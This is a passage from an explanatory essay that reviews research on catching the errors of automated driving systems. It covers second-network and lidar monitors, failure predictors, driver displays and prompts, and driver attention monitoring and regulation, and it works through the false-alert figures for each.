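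In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) analyse a similar conflict for AI systems that give advice. In their model, people ignore the advice when they are confident. When they are unsure, they are more likely to follow it the more often the AI agreed with them when they were confident. An AI that often contradicts confident people therefore loses influence over the decisions where they need help. The researchers prove that, in general, a single network cannot be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them.

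One proposed method switches between two networks, one trained to agree with people when they are confident and the other trained to be right when people are unsure. In tests that used data on human accuracy and confidence, this raised the accuracy of a simulated human-AI team by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. The method suits an AI that gives advice better than one that drives a car. In the model, agreeing with a confident person who is wrong does no immediate harm, because that person would have ignored the advice. But if a car's detector copied a driver who was confident that the road was empty, both could miss an obstacle.

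### Checking the machine with another machine

A second network can reveal some of the first one's errors. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed alerting a person whenever two independently trained networks disagree. They tested the idea on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the main network and VGG-16, another convolutional network, as its critic.

The two networks disagreed on 23.3% of the pictures, and these included 58% of ResNet-50's errors. About 38% of the disagreements were false alerts, because ResNet-50 was right. If a person labelled every flagged picture correctly, the error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen pictures would reduce it only to 19.3%.

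The other 42% of ResNet-50's errors raised no alert because both networks gave the same wrong answer. Machines may also share errors on other tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models that made judgements about AI safety, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model.

Fridman and colleagues also tested their method on recordings of Tesla's first Autopilot. They trained a network on 420 hours of automated driving to steer from camera images, then added up the differences between its steering and Autopilot's over one second. They used this total to predict, with 90.4% accuracy, whether Autopilot would disengage within the next five seconds, either by itself or because the driver took over.

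That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of samples from disengagement periods and from other driving. Disengagements are much rarer on the road. The recordings contained 6,500 of them, and the researchers counted six seconds around each, for a total of about 11 hours out of 420. If the system is wrong 9.6% of the time in both kinds of period, about 80% of the seconds it flags will be false alerts, or more than five minutes per hour of driving.

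A disengagement also isn't necessarily a machine error, and drivers had already dealt with many of these situations without an alert. Comparing the two systems' steering may not reveal a missed van, since both could keep the car centred in its lane while it drives towards the van. The researchers later installed the system in a Tesla and demonstrated it in rush-hour traffic, but did not measure whether it helped the driver respond.

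Waiting for an alert also leaves the driver less time to react. The system compares steering over one second and can take up to 0.2 seconds to update its display. In the motorway example, a driver who waited for the alert would have about 1.3 of the original 2.5 seconds left to start braking.

#### A lidar check

Buerkle and colleagues designed a lidar monitor that finds solid objects the main detector has missed and adds them to the list of objects. This reduces the machine's own miss rate, and the car can respond without the driver's help. The table shows how the monitor performed with a neural-network detector on about 3,050 objects near the car.

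| System | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Main detector, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Main detector, confidence threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Main detector at 0.5, with the monitor | 4 | 62 |

With the monitor, the system had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the detector alone at the lower threshold, because the monitor adds evidence about the height of whatever is ahead. The four objects it missed were largely hidden, each behind another vehicle that the system had detected.

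The false alarms made up 2% of the combined system's reports and came from things like low branches, roadside plants and spray behind another car. Predicting how often the car would brake unnecessarily would require a different figure, the chance of a false alarm on an empty road.

The test covered objects up to 36 metres ahead. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, and braking at 6 m/s² over that distance would only slow it to about 78 km/h. The result is more relevant to town driving than to the van on the motorway. The main detector also used lidar, so a problem with that sensor could affect both systems. The monitor might add more to a detector that uses only cameras, but this test did not measure that.

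A monitor is usually simpler than the system it checks, partly so that it can run on less powerful hardware certified for safety. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* that a simpler monitor can detect only some of the main system's errors. But a complete second system would need much more computing power, and the weaker of the two would often determine how the car behaved.

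#### Predicting when the network will fail

Other monitors estimate whether the detector is likely to fail, without looking for the missed object. Salvi and colleagues trained several that use the weather, time of day, road type, and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. They tested the monitors on dashcam images, counting a missed car directly ahead as hazardous.

The researchers' own monitor, which expresses what it has learned as readable rules, raised false alerts on only 3% of images but caught none of the hazardous misses. A neural network caught about 85% of them but raised false alerts on 77% of images. A monitor that guessed at random caught about 40% and raised false alerts on 43%. Only about 0.5% of the images, roughly a dozen, contained a hazardous miss, so these catch rates are very uncertain.

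The researchers argue that their monitor had little left to catch because they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. Even if so, a monitor that catches nothing does not help the driver. The underlying difficulty is that weather and image quality describe the whole scene, so they can show that misses are more likely, but not which car the detector has missed.

Han and Zhang trained a "mentor" network to predict from the picture itself whether another network would label it correctly. Training worked best on pictures with tiny adversarial changes, and mentors trained this way could also predict errors on ordinary and unfamiliar pictures. The best mentor, called SuperMentor, was more accurate on average than simpler methods for every type of error.

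Errors are rare on the road, so a mentor's average accuracy doesn't show how many false alerts it would raise there. Suppose the main network is wrong about 1% of objects, and the mentor judges both errors and correct answers correctly 90% of the time. The mentor would raise 11 false alerts for every error it caught. It also predicts only whether a label is wrong, so it has no label to check when the detector misses an object.

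| Check | Errors caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Second network, ImageNet pictures | 58% | 12% of correctly labelled pictures |
| Second network, Autopilot steering | About 90% of disengagement periods | About 10% of other periods |
| Lidar monitor | 86 of the main detector's 90 misses | False alarms rose from 9 to 62 |
| Rule-based monitor of driving conditions | None of the hazardous misses | 3% of images |
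| Neural-network monitor of driving conditions | About 85% of the hazardous misses | 77% of images |

The lidar monitor has the strongest results of the checks in this table and is the only one that uses direct evidence of the missed object. The others mostly detect disagreement or difficult conditions, but they might still be useful for making the car drive more cautiously.

### Giving the driver more information

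Some cars show the driver the vehicles and people they have detected. In principle, this lets the driver see when the car has missed something without warning, such as a van ahead that doesn't appear on the display. But to notice the omission, the driver has to compare the display with the road, and at 108 km/h the car travels 30 metres during a one-second look at the screen.

In letter-search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, the boxes a machine drew did not help people find the letters it had missed. This gives reason to doubt that a display of detected objects would help a driver notice what the car has missed. Such a display may still help a driver learn over many trips what the car tends to miss, but the experiments did not test this.

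A car can also display an estimate of its own reliability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes earlier studies in which continuous information about a system's confidence helped people decide how far to trust it. In the paper's own experiment, however, such a display had little effect without a prompt.

Participants flew a simulated drone over a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a picture themselves. In good weather, the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a storm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%, while people who examined the pictures themselves were right more than 80% of the time. An indicator on the screen showed the drop in reliability throughout.

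Some participants received a prompt if they kept choosing the automatic inspection in the storm. Depending on the group, the prompt was a warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The results cover the 116 of 194 participants who completed enough inspections.

| Group | Chose to inspect for themselves in the storm | Correct inspections in the storm |
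|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

Without a prompt, people did not inspect significantly more pictures in the storm than in good weather, even though they could hear the thunder and see the indicator. People who got the written message inspected far more. They also became significantly better at telling whether a road had potholes, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38 for the group without prompts.

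The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, possibly because each group had fewer than 30 people. The higher accuracy with the written message is still probably real. If people are right 88% of the time and the drone 50%, inspecting 22% of the pictures by hand should give an overall accuracy of 58%, and inspecting 63% should give 74%. The actual results were close to this, at 60% and 72%.

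The drone experiment is some of the best evidence that a prompt can change what people do, not just how much they say they trust a machine. But the researchers controlled the drone's reliability, so their software could detect when people were relying on it too much. A car that misses a van with no sign of the error can't detect this overreliance, though it could still prompt the driver in conditions where its detector generally does worse, such as darkness. The participants also had seconds to choose and no road to watch, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a driver would respond.

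#### Asking the driver to identify an object

A car that detects an object but cannot identify it could ask the driver. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *CooperationCaptcha*, tested this with 28 people who played a game on a phone while a simulated car drove itself. About ten seconds before the car reached an unclear sign or traffic light, it beeped, slowed down and showed a picture of the object. In one version, people chose from several possible answers on a touchscreen, and in the other they named the object aloud.

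With the touchscreen, people identified 87.5% of the objects correctly and took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds when speaking. They rated both versions as easy to use and fairly suitable for the purpose. Most of their difficulties arose when the answer depended on something the still picture didn't show, such as where a sign stood or whether a light was flashing.

This method lets the driver correct a label, but it may make it harder for the driver to notice an object the car has missed elsewhere on the road. Of the 28 participants, 25 said they had barely looked at the road or had not looked at all, even while answering. They relied on the picture on the touchscreen. Looking at the screen might be acceptable at Level 3, but at Level 2 it would distract the driver from supervising. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel 120 metres if the driver took four seconds to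 answer.

The method also depends on the car detecting the object and registering its own uncertainty, so it can't help when the car misses an object and gives no warning. Walch and colleagues had no comparison group driving without the system. Their results show that people can answer such questions and don't mind doing so, but not that the answers would prevent crashes.

### Keeping the driver watching

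Many cars with partial automation use a camera to check where the driver is looking, and warn a driver who looks away for too long. Older systems often relied on steering wheel sensors, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. A camera can detect that, although it may have trouble with sunglasses or poor light.

Such warnings don't prevent every crash. In a simulator experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, three of the 45 drivers hit the barrier that the car didn't respond to, despite the warnings. The experiment had no group without warnings, so it can't show how much they helped.

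Regulators and safety organisations increasingly expect this kind of monitoring. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 km/h and above, the system must warn a driver who has looked down, for instance at a phone, for about three and a half seconds. UN Regulation No. 171, which applies to Level 2 systems in Europe and several other countries, requires the car to monitor whether the driver stays engaged and to give increasingly urgent warnings if not.

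A limit of three and a half seconds prevents very long glances, but the driver in the motorway example had to start braking within two and a half seconds. Someone who looked down just before the van came within 150 metres could run out of time to brake before the first warning. With a shorter limit, the system would catch more of these glances but also warn drivers who are only adjusting the heating, and frequent warnings could lead them to ignore the system or look for ways around it.

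In the United States, IIHS began rating the safeguards of partial automation systems in 2024. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. To get a good rating, a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings, and stay off if the seat belt is unfastened or automatic emergency braking is off. The ratings measure which safeguards a car has but don't measure how many of the car's errors its drivers would catch.

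All 21 drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had their eyes on the obstacle, so even perfect attention monitoring would leave some of the car's misses uncaught. If drivers watched the road 80% of the time, could see 95% of the objects that the car misses, and in 72% of those cases realised in time that they must act, they would catch 55% of the car's misses. If monitoring raised the time spent watching to 95%, they would catch 65%. If drivers instead realised in time that they must act in 90% of cases, they would catch 68% without watching any more than before.

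Making both improvements would raise the figure to 81%, but a camera can measure only the first. It can detect that a driver's eyes are pointed at the van, but not whether the driver is waiting for the car to brake. A warning to watch the road doesn't help a driver who is already watching it. That driver needs to know that the car may not stop, and explaining this beforehand was not enough for the Swedish drivers who crashed. Okamura and Yamada's results with a written message suggest that the timing and wording of such a reminder matter, but they tested it on people inspecting potholes, not on drivers approaching an obstacle.
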